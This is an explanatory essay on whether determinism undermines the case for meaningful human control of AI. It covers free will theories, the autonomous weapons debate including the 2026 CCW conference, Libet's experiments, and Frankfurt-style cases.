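# Does determinism undermine the case for meaningful human control of AI?

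## What is the argument, and what is it an argument against?

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. Some people use it to argue that nothing is lost when artificial intelligence (AI) takes over a decision from a human, which is the argument from determinism. They say a judge hands down a harsh sentence because of her inherited temperament, her training and a brain state she didn't choose, just as a computer recommends one because of its code and training data. On this view, genes, upbringing and physics have programmed the judge much as engineers have programmed the computer.

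The argument from determinism is an argument against meaningful human control, the principle that humans must keep enough control over a machine's important decisions to be answerable for them. The principle grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Philosophers have since applied it to self-driving cars and other civilian systems. If the argument works, people never had the kind of control that the principle says they must keep.

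### The four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Earlier causes fix every human choice.
2. So a human is programmed in the sense in which a machine is.
3. A programmed chooser has no control or responsibility worth preserving.
4. So replacing a human chooser with a machine loses nothing.

Step 1 applies determinism to people. The argument does not need strict determinism. Some physical events may be random, and perhaps a few of them affect whether a neuron fires, but a choice that depends on a random event in the brain seems no more the person's own doing than one determined by earlier causes. A defender can therefore answer an appeal to quantum mechanics by changing step 1 to read "earlier causes and chance."

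Step 2 depends on what "programmed" means. If it means only "having causes that settle the outcome", then step 2 follows directly from step 1, but rivers and landslides are also programmed in this sense. If it means that somebody wrote the instructions with a purpose in mind, step 2 needs a separate defence, because nobody wrote instructions for the judge.

Step 3 is the argument's main philosophical claim. It concerns value, and no finding in genetics or physics entails it. Accepting it requires believing that control and responsibility are worth having only if they come from outside the chain of cause and effect.

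Step 4 does not follow from the first three steps. If a householder replaces a smoke alarm with a thermostat, the household is less protected against fire, even though both devices are fully determined and neither is responsible for what it does. Two choosers can likewise be equally determined and still differ in what they respond to and in what happens when they go wrong. To reach step 4, the defender must add the premise that control and responsibility, in the sense that step 3 denies, were the only things the human brought to the decision that the machine does not.

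### Two claims that people confuse with it

The first is that machines perform better. The claim that software reads a scan more accurately than a radiologist, or drives more safely than a commuter, is an empirical claim about one task. If it is true, even someone who believes in the fullest kind of free will has a reason to delegate that task, and determinism doesn't help the case if it is false. US policy shows how far performance alone can settle the question of delegation. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares the Department of Defense, which in 2012 required human judgement over the use of autonomous weapons, with the Department of Transportation, whose later guidance on automated vehicles stopped assuming that a human must be in control. It found fear of losing control over life-and-death decisions in the military debate, and hope for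 practical benefits from removing the driver in the transport debate. A theory of free will explains neither department's policy.

The other claim is that technical progress is inevitable, so resisting delegation is pointless. This forecast does not follow from determinism. If determinism is true, the past has fixed whether states will ban autonomous weapons, but we cannot tell from determinism alone whether they will. A person who moves from "everything has causes" to "automation will win whatever anyone does" has moved from determinism to fatalism, the view that the outcome will arrive regardless of human effort. Even if the forecast were true, it would not establish step 4, because an inevitable change can still be a loss.

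### Turing, Skinner and Harari

The comparison between people and programmed machines is as old as the theory of AI. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Alan Turing (1950) discussed her objection in the paper that introduced the imitation game, a test of whether an interrogator can tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He also considered a variant, that a machine can never do anything really new, and replied by asking whether anyone can be certain that his own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

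Later in the paper, Turing came closer to steps 1 and 2. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can follow consciously, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to the body, such as that a man will squeak if pinched. He argued that although nobody has a complete set of rules of conduct, no amount of searching could show that complete laws of behaviour do not exist, and that a creature governed by such laws would be "some sort of machine". Turing also proposed building a program that imitates a child's mind and educating it, and he compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material.

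That is a good part of the everyday argument, genes and upbringing included. But Turing wanted to remove a reason for thinking that machines cannot think. He used the comparison to raise our view of machines, whereas the argument from determinism uses it to lower our view of humans. He did not dismiss a scientist's work for having grown from what others taught, and he did not discuss who ought to make which decisions. He also did not think that lawful behaviour must be dull or transparent. He reported that machines surprised him very often, and he defied anyone to predict the replies of a program he had set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage.

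The American behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner went further, denying that people originate anything, as Lovelace had denied it of machines. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) called for a technology of behaviour and asked his readers not to flinch at the idea of controlling human beings. He wrote that it is a mistake to believe that man "initiates, originates and creates" (quoted in *Manipulation or Motivation*, a critical essay on the book in Christianity Today). He also wrote that, as the science advances, the autonomous agent to which people have traditionally credited behaviour is "replaced by the environment" (*Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 9*, posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022).

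So Skinner accepted steps 1 and 2, at least in their wide sense, and had little use for praise and blame in the ordinary sense. But he disagreed with step 3 about control. He rejected the idea of an inner agent and still cared a great deal about who controls whom and how. To prevent the misuse of controlling power, he wrote in another of the extracts in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 9*, one must look "not at the controller himself but at the contingencies" under which the controller acts. He also thought that control runs both ways, since the experimenter's apparatus controls the pigeon and the pigeon's behaviour controls what the experimenter does next. Elsewhere in the book he called for "countercontrol", meaning arrangements that make those in power feel the consequences of how they use it. If sentencing were to be handed to a computer, a follower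 of Skinner would want to know what consequences would shape the computer's behaviour and whether the people it sentenced could challenge it, and asking this makes sense only if something could be lost in the handover.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari came nearest to step 4. In *Homo Deus* (published in English in 2016), he wrote that organisms are algorithms, and that the algorithms making up a human being take decisions "either deterministically or randomly – but not freely". He inferred that an external algorithm could in theory know a person better than the person does, and he described a future in which authority passes from individuals to such systems. But he offered this future as a possibility to consider, and he never called it harmless. The book ends with open questions, including whether organisms really are just algorithms and whether intelligence is worth more than consciousness.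 If consciousness has value of its own, something valuable could be lost when a highly intelligent system without it takes over a decision.

Harari has since become one of the better-known critics of handing decisions to AI. In *Nexus* (2024), he warns that AI, unlike the printing press or the atom bomb, can make decisions by itself, and he calls for institutions that can catch and correct its errors. This position is consistent with his doubts about free will. In a 2018 *Guardian* essay, he argued that the people who believe most firmly in free will are the easiest to manipulate, because they see no need to guard against manipulation. He concluded from nearly the same first two steps that we should be more vigilant about algorithms.

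### The positions on free will

Philosophers sort themselves by what they think determinism would do to control and responsibility, and the sorting shows who can resist the argument where.

Compatibilism is the view that people can have control and moral responsibility even if determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume required only that an action come from the agent's own desires and character, without coercion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain that compatibilists now require more because the actions of a person with a serious mental disorder may also come from inner desires, and few would hold that person responsible. Compatibilists now usually require a capacity for rational control.

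Incompatibilism is the view that determinism would rule out free will and moral responsibility. It leaves open whether determinism is true. Libertarians, in the non-political sense, are incompatibilists who think that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the libertarian's free will as a "contra-causal" power that escapes biological and social influence. Some libertarians require less. Robert Kane, for instance, requires only that the causes leave more than one outcome open at certain moments.

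A free will sceptic holds that nobody has the free will needed to deserve blame or praise, whether or not determinism is true. The sceptic denies basic desert, which means deserving blame or praise simply for what one did, not because blaming or praising has good effects. Determinism is only one reason for this position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list others: luck pervades people's lives, neurobiology may fully explain their choices, and unconscious processes drive much of what they do.

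A libertarian rejects step 1. A compatibilist can accept step 1, and step 2 in its wide sense, but will reject step 3. The free will sceptic is the most likely of the three to support the argument, but only in part, because scepticism about basic desert covers one kind of responsibility, while step 3 covers every kind of control and responsibility worth having. A person can believe that no soldier deserves to suffer for a war crime and still want somebody to be in a position to prevent the next one.

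### Where meaningful human control comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the arms debate in 2013. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the group's principle that "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of decisions about lethal military operations, and so remain morally responsible for them. Diplomats began using the phrase in 2014, when talks on autonomous weapons opened in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

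The debate already had three terms for the human's role, which Human Rights Watch had popularised in 2012. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with no human input. Real weapons do not always fit one label, because some of a weapon's functions can be autonomous while others are not. Firlej and Taeihagh cite the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, whose motion detectors find targets automatically but whose trigger is not autonomous. With many precision-guided munitions, by contrast, a person picks the target, and the munition steers and detonates itself.

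A person can be in the loop and still control very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator whose whole job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", an example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Such an operator makes a causal difference to every strike, but she may lack the information to judge any of them, be too exhausted to respond well, or misunderstand what the system can do. Others may also have already made the important choices when they wrote the software or drew up the list of targets. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude these cases.

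The United States drew a different lesson from the same button. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and avoids the word "control". American delegates argued in Geneva that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgement if she only approves its recommendations by reflex. People could instead exercise judgement when they design and test the system. Firlej and Taeihagh call this indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the system's performance. They contrast it with direct control, such as an operator's power to override. They add that the directive relies on direct control in hard cases, because a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended must break off or ask for further human input.

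Scholars who accept the principle of meaningful human control disagree about what satisfies it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Mark Roorda thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures can be enough, because humans plan the attack and choose the means. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro want a human decision close in time to each individual attack.

People disagree about what meaningful human control requires, but the principle has three purposes, each answering an objection to autonomous weapons. The first is to reduce wrongful harm. Critics doubt that machines can tell combatants from civilians, or weigh military advantage against civilian deaths, as the laws of war require. The second is to keep someone answerable. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it may be hard to hold any soldier or commander responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap. The third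 is to respect the people the weapons are used against. The Holy See, among others, has argued that letting a machine decide whether a person lives or dies is wrong in itself, however well the machine performs.

Of these purposes, Step 3 most directly threatens answerability, at least where being answerable means deserving blame. It barely affects the first purpose, since a strike that kills a civilian does the same harm whether or not the person who might have called it off had free will. Its effect on respect is less clear, and depends on whether only a free agent can give what people owe one another.

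The argument is harder to make against the principle as a whole. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to give meaningful human control its first full philosophical theory, and they based it on compatibilism. They took guidance control, a compatibilist account of responsible action, and turned it into requirements for the design of machines. They avoided a libertarian defence partly because, if responsibility depends on an exclusively human power to escape causation, any delegation of a decision to a machine seems to remove responsibility. A compatibilist can say which delegations preserve it. The argument from determinism is strongest against someone who wants a human in charge because only humans stand outside the causal order. Their theory doesn't assume this, so step 3 needs an argument that compatibilism is false to work against it.

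### After Geneva, November 2026

The principle has wide support in the diplomatic talks, but no treaty establishes it. In 2023 the members of the CCW told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a running draft. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states agreed.

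The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, was the chance to begin those negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of talks, with a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) more carefully describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

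The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting through the last night. According to his article *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the text at 2 a.m. was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

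Russia was the most stubborn opponent of binding rules, but not the only one. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on other outlets' coverage, reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats also named the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts. The reasons on record are legal and strategic, and do not concern whether soldiers have free will. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that Russia and the United States wanted more freedom to develop them.

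Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" while conceding that one could see the glass as half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the guardian of the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Under the mandate the conference adopted, the government experts will work on an instrument through 2027 and 2028 and report back in 2028. Only then will the member states decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

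## If choices are determined, do deliberation and control still make a difference?

Step 3 of the argument from determinism is that a programmed chooser has no control worth preserving. Many people accept this step because they think that if earlier causes already fix the outcome, deliberating or intervening cannot change anything. That conclusion follows from fatalism, and from bypassing (the idea that a person's beliefs, wants and deliberation play no part in what she does), but not from determinism, although both are easy to mistake for it.

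Suppose a doctor notices a rash, suspects the new medicine and changes the prescription, and the patient lives. If determinism is true, earlier causes fixed each of these events, but the patient still lived because the doctor noticed the rash. If fatalism is true, the patient would have lived whatever the doctor did. If bypassing is true, the doctor would have written the same prescription whatever she thought about the rash.

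### The lazy argument

People have confused determinism with fatalism for more than two thousand years. The Stoics held that everything happens by fate, meaning an unbroken chain of causes. Their opponents answered with the "lazy" or "idle" argument, which Cicero sets out in *De Fato* (44 BC, translated by H. Rackham in 1942). According to this argument, if you are ill, either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to. In both cases the outcome will be the same whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

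Cicero thought the argument deserved its name, because anyone who followed it consistently would never do anything. He also noticed that it doesn't need fate, since it works the same way with "it has always been true that you will recover" in place of "it is fated that you will recover". So even people who reject determinism have a reason to find the error in it.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. A simple fact holds whatever else happens, and his example was that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever Socrates does. A complex fact depends on other events. Laius cannot have a son, Oedipus, without sleeping with a woman, and Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Recovery from an illness is usually complex too. If you are fated to recover because a doctor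 treats you, then calling the doctor is also fated. Chrysippus called such events co-fated.

The error can also be stated in symbols. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, write determinism as □[(P₀ & L) → P], where P₀ is the state of the world at some past time, L is the laws of nature, P is the state of the world now, and the box means "necessarily". The necessity applies to the whole conditional, so given that past and those laws, this present had to follow. A fatalist treats the past and the laws as themselves necessary and concludes □P, that the present had to be this way unconditionally. Determinism allows that a different past, perhaps one in which nobody called the doctor, could have led to a different present.

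A defender of the argument from determinism might say that it makes no difference whether a human is watching tonight's drone strike, because earlier causes have already fixed whether it will kill a civilian. She would be repeating the mistake of the lazy argument, with a supervisor in place of the doctor. If no civilian dies, that may be because the supervisor saw a school bus on her screen and called off the strike.

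The next eclipse is one of Chrysippus's simple facts, because it will happen whatever anyone does. A supervisor with no abort button is almost as powerless over a strike. Whether a particular strike is like the eclipse or like Milo's match depends on how people have built and staffed the system, not on whether determinism is true.

### Do people hear "determined" as "bypassed"?

Bypassing is a stranger idea than fatalism, but surveys suggest that descriptions of determinism often bring it to mind. Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, argued that this is why many people think determinism rules out responsibility. Surveys can't establish whether determinism does rule it out, but they may show whether people who find the argument from determinism convincing are reacting to determinism or to something else.

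In their experiment, as Björnsson describes it in *Incompatibilism and "Bypassed" Agency*, roughly 250 people each read one of four descriptions of a determined universe. Two came from an earlier experiment by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe and used Universe A, where what happened before completely causes everything that happens, in contrast to Universe B, where human decisions are the one exception. One Universe A description asked about people in general, and the other about Bill, who burns down his house to kill his wife and children. The other two descriptions used Universe C, which starts again and again from the same conditions under the same laws and runs the same way every time. One of these was also about people in general, and the other was about Jill, who steals a necklace.

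Participants then rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three concerned moral responsibility, free will and blame. The other four measured bypassing with the claims that people's decisions, wants and beliefs "have no effect on what they end up being caused to do", and that people have no control over what they do.

People who thought that the characters' mental states did nothing were much less likely to hold the characters responsible; the correlation between the two sets of answers was −0.73. In a second study, Murray and Nahmias added a passage explaining that mental states are part of the causal chain leading to action. Bypassing answers became less common and attributions of responsibility rose. But Rose and Nichols report in *The Lesson of Bypassing* that among readers of the general version of Universe A, the share giving bypassing answers fell only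 from 66% to 49%, so about half still denied that beliefs and decisions affect what people do, even though they had just read that they do.

Rose and Nichols think Murray and Nahmias got the causal order wrong. Agreement with the bypassing statements might predict denials of free will without causing them. They asked 60 people about either Universe A or Universe B and compared two causal models. The model in which determinism leads people to agree with the bypassing statements, and this leads them to deny free will and responsibility, fitted the data badly (p = 0.001, where a low value means a poor fit). The model in which people first deny free will and responsibility, and this leads them to agree with the bypassing statements, fitted well (p = 0.34).

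People who deny free will might agree that decisions have no effect if they think nobody in a determined universe makes decisions. In another study, with 95 participants, Rose and Nichols asked whether people in such a universe make decisions at all, and 47% said no. Only 12% of those asked about arithmetic said that people there don't add numbers, and nobody denied that trees fall over. Rose and Nichols conclude that many people's incompatibilism is sincere and goes deeper than philosophers had supposed.

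That is a fair challenge to Murray and Nahmias, though the samples were small, and Rose and Nichols excluded 63 of the 158 people recruited for the study of decisions for failing comprehension questions. The result was also weaker when they gave more context. In a third study, they described John reading a menu and ordering French fries, and asked whether he had made a decision before he spoke. Those who read his story first gave an average of 3.94 out of 6, slightly towards agreeing that he had, even though the story stated that his order had to happen.

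Björnsson offers a different reading. He asked 155 people whether earlier events in Universe A typically cause an agent's actions by affecting what the agent believes and wants. This is the opposite of bypassing, and 122 agreed. But those who agreed were slightly more likely than the rest to endorse the "no effect" statements. Björnsson suggests that by "no effect" they meant "no independent input". On this reading, they understood that beliefs and wants cause actions, but thought they only pass on the influence of earlier events.

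Other researchers doubt that such surveys measure views about determinism at all. Nadelhoffer and colleagues tested 585 participants for fatalism, bypassing and the belief that people in a determined universe could choose differently with exactly the same past, and 81% made at least one of these mistakes. The test was strict, since agreeing with a single statement was enough to fail. A well-informed incompatibilist could accept one of the bypassing statements, that it is "not up to John" whether he eats fries. When the researchers used average scores instead, 70% still failed. However, *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (2015) reports five studies in which people did distinguish determinism from fatalism.

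Surveys don't settle what the public thinks about free will, but one finding about wording bears on the argument from determinism. Nahmias and Thompson's *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* describes a 2007 experiment in which people were more willing to hold someone responsible when a story traced an action to thoughts, desires and plans than when it traced the same kind of action to chemical reactions and neural processes, though both stories were equally deterministic. "Genes, upbringing and physics have programmed the judge" is a description of the neural kind, and it leaves out her reading of the case file, which also helps cause the sentence she hands down.

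The other finding, which Rose and Nichols report, comes from Knobe. He asked people whether the programs and data of computers in a determined universe have no effect on what the computers do, and most disagreed. So people who readily say that a determined person's thoughts have no effect on what the person does will also say that a determined computer's program has a great effect on what the computer does. Anyone who holds both views will find it easy to believe that a machine can take over from a human without loss. But according to step 2 of the argument, humans and machines are programmed in the same sense. If that is right, the judge's beliefs should explain her sentence as much as the code explains the computer's recommendation.

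### Libet's clock

Some people believe in bypassing because of neuroscience, not because they have misunderstood determinism. In the best-known experiment, published in 1983, the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot travel round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements.

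The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported feeling the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. The brain seemed to have started some 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of it. Many readers concluded that the brain decides and that the conscious decision is an afterthought. Libet didn't go that far, because he thought consciousness could still veto the movement in the remaining time.

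The timing alone would not establish bypassing. Every determinist expects decisions to have causes in the brain, and some of those causes will come before awareness. Establishing bypassing requires showing that the brain had already settled on moving when the readiness potential began, so that the person's later conscious thoughts made no difference.

In 2012 the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and his colleagues gave a reason to doubt this. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down. If an experimenter tells someone to move at any moment, and no moment is better than another, this drift may determine the timing, with the person moving when it happens to cross a threshold. Researchers then align the recordings by the moment of movement and average the activity leading up to it. Because every recording ends in a crossing, the average rises gradually towards the movement, even if the brain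 had not decided anything when the rise began. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) refined the model with noise that, like real brain activity, is correlated from one moment to the next.

The model made a prediction that Libet's account did not. If people sometimes have to press a button when they hear an unexpected sound, they should respond fastest when the drift is already close to the threshold. A slow build-up should therefore appear before the sound on those trials, even though the person was not preparing to move. *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a 2016 review, reports that a second experiment by Schurger's group confirmed this. On Schurger's account, the brain commits to moving much later than Libet supposed, near the moment when people say they decided.

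This weakens the case for bypassing but doesn't refute it. The 2016 review points out that the build-up still comes before conscious awareness, so it still helps to predict the movement. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a 2019 review, asks what a conscious decision to move now contributes if a random fluctuation sets the time. Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential is. *Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study that puts its start at around two seconds before movement, calls its role in starting an action contested.

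Even if Libet interpreted his results correctly, his experiment is a poor guide to the decisions that matter for AI. His participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so they had nothing to deliberate about. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) had people choose between charities. The readiness potential was largely absent when the choice affected which charity would receive a $1,000 donation, but it appeared when the choice made no difference to the donations. A nurse who reads a chart, finds an allergy and stops a pump takes many seconds to do so, and what is written on the chart affects whether the nurse stops the pump.

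### Caused and controlled

Fatalism and bypassing both misdescribe how doctors and nurses save patients. But someone might accept that deliberation affects what happens and still feel that the past controls the person who deliberates. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that this worry confuses being caused with being controlled.

By Dennett's definition, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. A child with a radio transmitter controls a model aeroplane in this sense if she wants it to go somewhere, can see where it is going and can correct its course. If the plane flies out of range, she no longer controls it, although her earlier steering is still among the causes of where it lands.

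The past caused the judge's temperament, but it doesn't control her, just as the child doesn't control the plane that has flown off. The past has no preference about her sentences and doesn't monitor or correct them. Other people can control her, such as a blackmailer who reads her rulings and threatens her when they displease him. The blackmailer takes away some of the control over her rulings that an ordinary causal history leaves her, whether or not determinism is true.

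People seem to draw the same distinction when a story makes it vivid. Nahmias and Thompson told 122 students about Jill, who wears a brain scanner that lets neuroscientists perfectly predict her every decision before she is aware of it. The scientists cannot change what she does. Of the students, 91% agreed that she voted of her own free will, and only 21% agreed that her reasons had no effect on what she did. In another version, which 166 people read, the scientists could change her decisions without her noticing by altering her brain activity. When they did, 80% said that she lacked free will. The prediction story doesn't state that determinism is true, so it isn't a clean test of compatibilism. But participants clearly saw other people's control over Jill's decisions as a greater threat to her free will than the fact that those decisions had causes in her brain.

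### A nurse, a timer and a coin

A person whose choices are determined can still prevent harm. Suppose that in each of two hospital wards, a pump is due to give 100 doses of a drug, 8 of them to patients who are allergic to it. In the first ward, a nurse checks each patient's chart before the dose is given. Earlier causes fix everything she does, including one lapse of attention. She stops 7 of the 8 dangerous doses and lets the 92 safe ones through. In the second ward, a timer runs the pump every four hours, and all 8 allergic patients get the drug.

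The nurse and the timer are equally determined, but the nurse's action depends on whether the patient is allergic, while the timer's depends only on the time. Philosophers call a process like hers reasons-responsive, and reasons-responsiveness is the main component of guidance control. A simple measure of it is the difference between how often she stops dangerous doses and how often she stops safe ones.

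| Who or what decides | Dangerous doses stopped (of 8) | Safe doses stopped (of 92) | Gap between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined nurse | 7 | 0 | 87.5 points |
| Fixed timer | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| Fair coin | 4 on average | 46 on average | 0 points |
| Nurse with a random step | 6.7 on average | 4.6 on average | about 79 points |

A critic may object that in a determined world the nurse was always going to check the charts, so it is meaningless to say what would have happened if she hadn't. This raises a real puzzle, because if she had acted differently, it seems that either the distant past would have been different or a law of nature would have been broken, and neither is easy to believe. In 2023 the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proposed a theory on which neither follows, but *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a commentary, questions his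 proposal. The hospital can test whether the nurse makes a difference without solving this puzzle, by comparing what she did with allergic patients and with the rest, or by comparing her ward with the one that has the timer. Engineers test thermostats in the same way, and nobody thinks a thermostat has to be undetermined to affect a room's temperature.

The last two rows show the effect of randomness. The coin stands in for a chooser whose choices are pure chance. It stops half the dangerous doses, but it also stops half the safe ones, because it does not respond to the allergy. In the last row, a random event in the nurse's brain settles one dose in ten, as a coin would, and she judges the rest as before. Her choices are then no longer fully determined, and she does her job slightly worse.

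The same holds for a language model. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, and software usually picks one by a weighted draw. The random numbers for the draw normally come from a formula, so the same starting number produces the same draws. If an engineer replaced the formula with a device that measures quantum noise, the choice of words would be undetermined in the strictest sense, but the model would be no better at noticing that a patient is allergic.

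Randomness can be useful, as when a guard rolls dice to vary her rounds and becomes harder to evade. But the benefit comes from her having a reason to use the dice and being able to stop using them. Libertarians such as Robert Kane place chance at moments when a person is torn between two options and has reasons for both. They don't claim that chance is control, and they still have to explain why the outcome is up to her.

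### A coin or a tyrant

The argument from determinism proves too much, because none of its four steps depends on what the machine can do. By the same reasoning, nothing would be lost if a judge decided sentences by tossing a coin, since earlier causes determine the coin's fall as much as they determine her judgement. Nor would anything be lost if a parliament handed its powers to a tyrant, since his choices are no less determined than its members'. The argument also works in reverse. If replacing a human with a machine loses nothing because both are determined, then replacing the machine with a human loses nothing either.

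Most defenders will want to say that the coin is different because it ignores the facts of the case, and that the tyrant is different because he is cruel and nobody can remove him. These are good answers. But a defender who gives them has to show that an AI system and the human it would replace do not differ in such ways, and she cannot show that by appealing to determinism.

An appeal to fate can be answered with another appeal to fate. The University of Vermont's *CLAS 196/PHIL 196* course notes quote a story from the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, in which Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, was beating a slave for theft. The slave protested that it was fated that he should steal. "Yes, and that you should be beaten," said Zeno. Likewise, if determinism excuses an official who hands sentencing to a machine, it equally excuses the people who campaign to stop her.

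### The determinist's best answer

A careful determinist can reject fatalism and bypassing, agree that the nurse's thinking saved seven patients, and still deny that the nurse was in control in the way people care about. She can use an argument from Carneades, a critic of the Stoics in the second century BC. Cicero reports that Carneades found the lazy argument careless and argued instead that if everything has antecedent causes, then everything happens in a tightly woven web of nature. If so, necessity brings everything about, and nothing is in our power. Carneades was sure that something is in our power, so he concluded that not everything has antecedent causes. The determinist instead accepts that everything has antecedent causes and concludes that nothing is in our power.

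On this version, deliberation is a real cause of what the nurse does, but it only passes on the influence of her genes, her training and that morning's chart, and she adds nothing of her own. Björnsson thinks his participants meant something close to this by "no effect". The view doesn't depend on a confusion about determinism, and pointing to the seven patients doesn't refute it.

Chrysippus replied by separating the causes that merely set something off from the principal causes of what it then does. Someone who pushes a cylinder starts it moving, but it rolls because of its own shape, and a cone given the same push would turn in a circle. Likewise, the chart prompts the nurse, but she stops the pump because of her own knowledge and concern for the patient. Cicero thought that Chrysippus ended up affirming necessity against his will, and a determinist will object that earlier causes also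 gave the cylinder its shape. The reply succeeds only if a response can be the nurse's own even though earlier causes made her the kind of person who would give it, which compatibilists believe and incompatibilists deny.

Even if the determinist is right that the nurse doesn't originate her choices, what the hospital loses by replacing her depends on what replaces her. A pump that checks the allergy records itself and stops all 8 dangerous doses would do this job better than she does, and a pump that sometimes opens the wrong patient's record might do it much worse. The determinist's point has more force on the question of who should answer for the eighth patient. If the nurse's lapse was determined by causes that predate her birth, perhaps she doesn't deserve blame for it. In that case, the hospital gains nothing by keeping her on just to have somebody who deserves the blame.

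## What control can a determined person have over a machine?

Chrysippus thought that a response could be a person's own even though it had earlier causes, but his example of a rolling cylinder doesn't explain how a nurse who stops a pump because of an allergy differs from one who stops it under hypnosis. Modern compatibilists have tried to explain the difference, and the account that matters most for machines is guidance control, under which a person is responsible for an act if it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive process. The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this account in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, and twenty years later Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their theory of meaningful human control on it.

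### An intervener who never intervenes

Most philosophers had taken for granted that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. The idea of guidance control grew out of an attack on this principle. The determinist can use the principle to argue directly for step 3. If the past and the laws of nature fixed what the nurse did, then in a natural sense she couldn't have done anything else, and so she isn't responsible.

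*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues that the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise is false. Circumstances can make an act unavoidable without causing it. The principle looks obvious because in familiar cases, such as hypnosis, the same circumstance both causes the act and makes it unavoidable.

Frankfurt began with a man called Jones, who has decided for his own reasons to do something. Somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, the threat excuses him. But suppose he acts on his earlier decision, although he would have given in to the threat without it. Frankfurt thought Jones is then as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. A defender of the principle can object that Jones could still have defied the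 threat and accepted the penalty.

So Frankfurt changed the example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal this. He watches Jones decide, and if he sees that Jones is about to decide against the act, he will make Jones do it, perhaps by manipulating Jones's brain. Black can predict the decision because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two decisions and never before the other. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it would be odd to excuse him on that ground, since everything happened just as it would have without Black.

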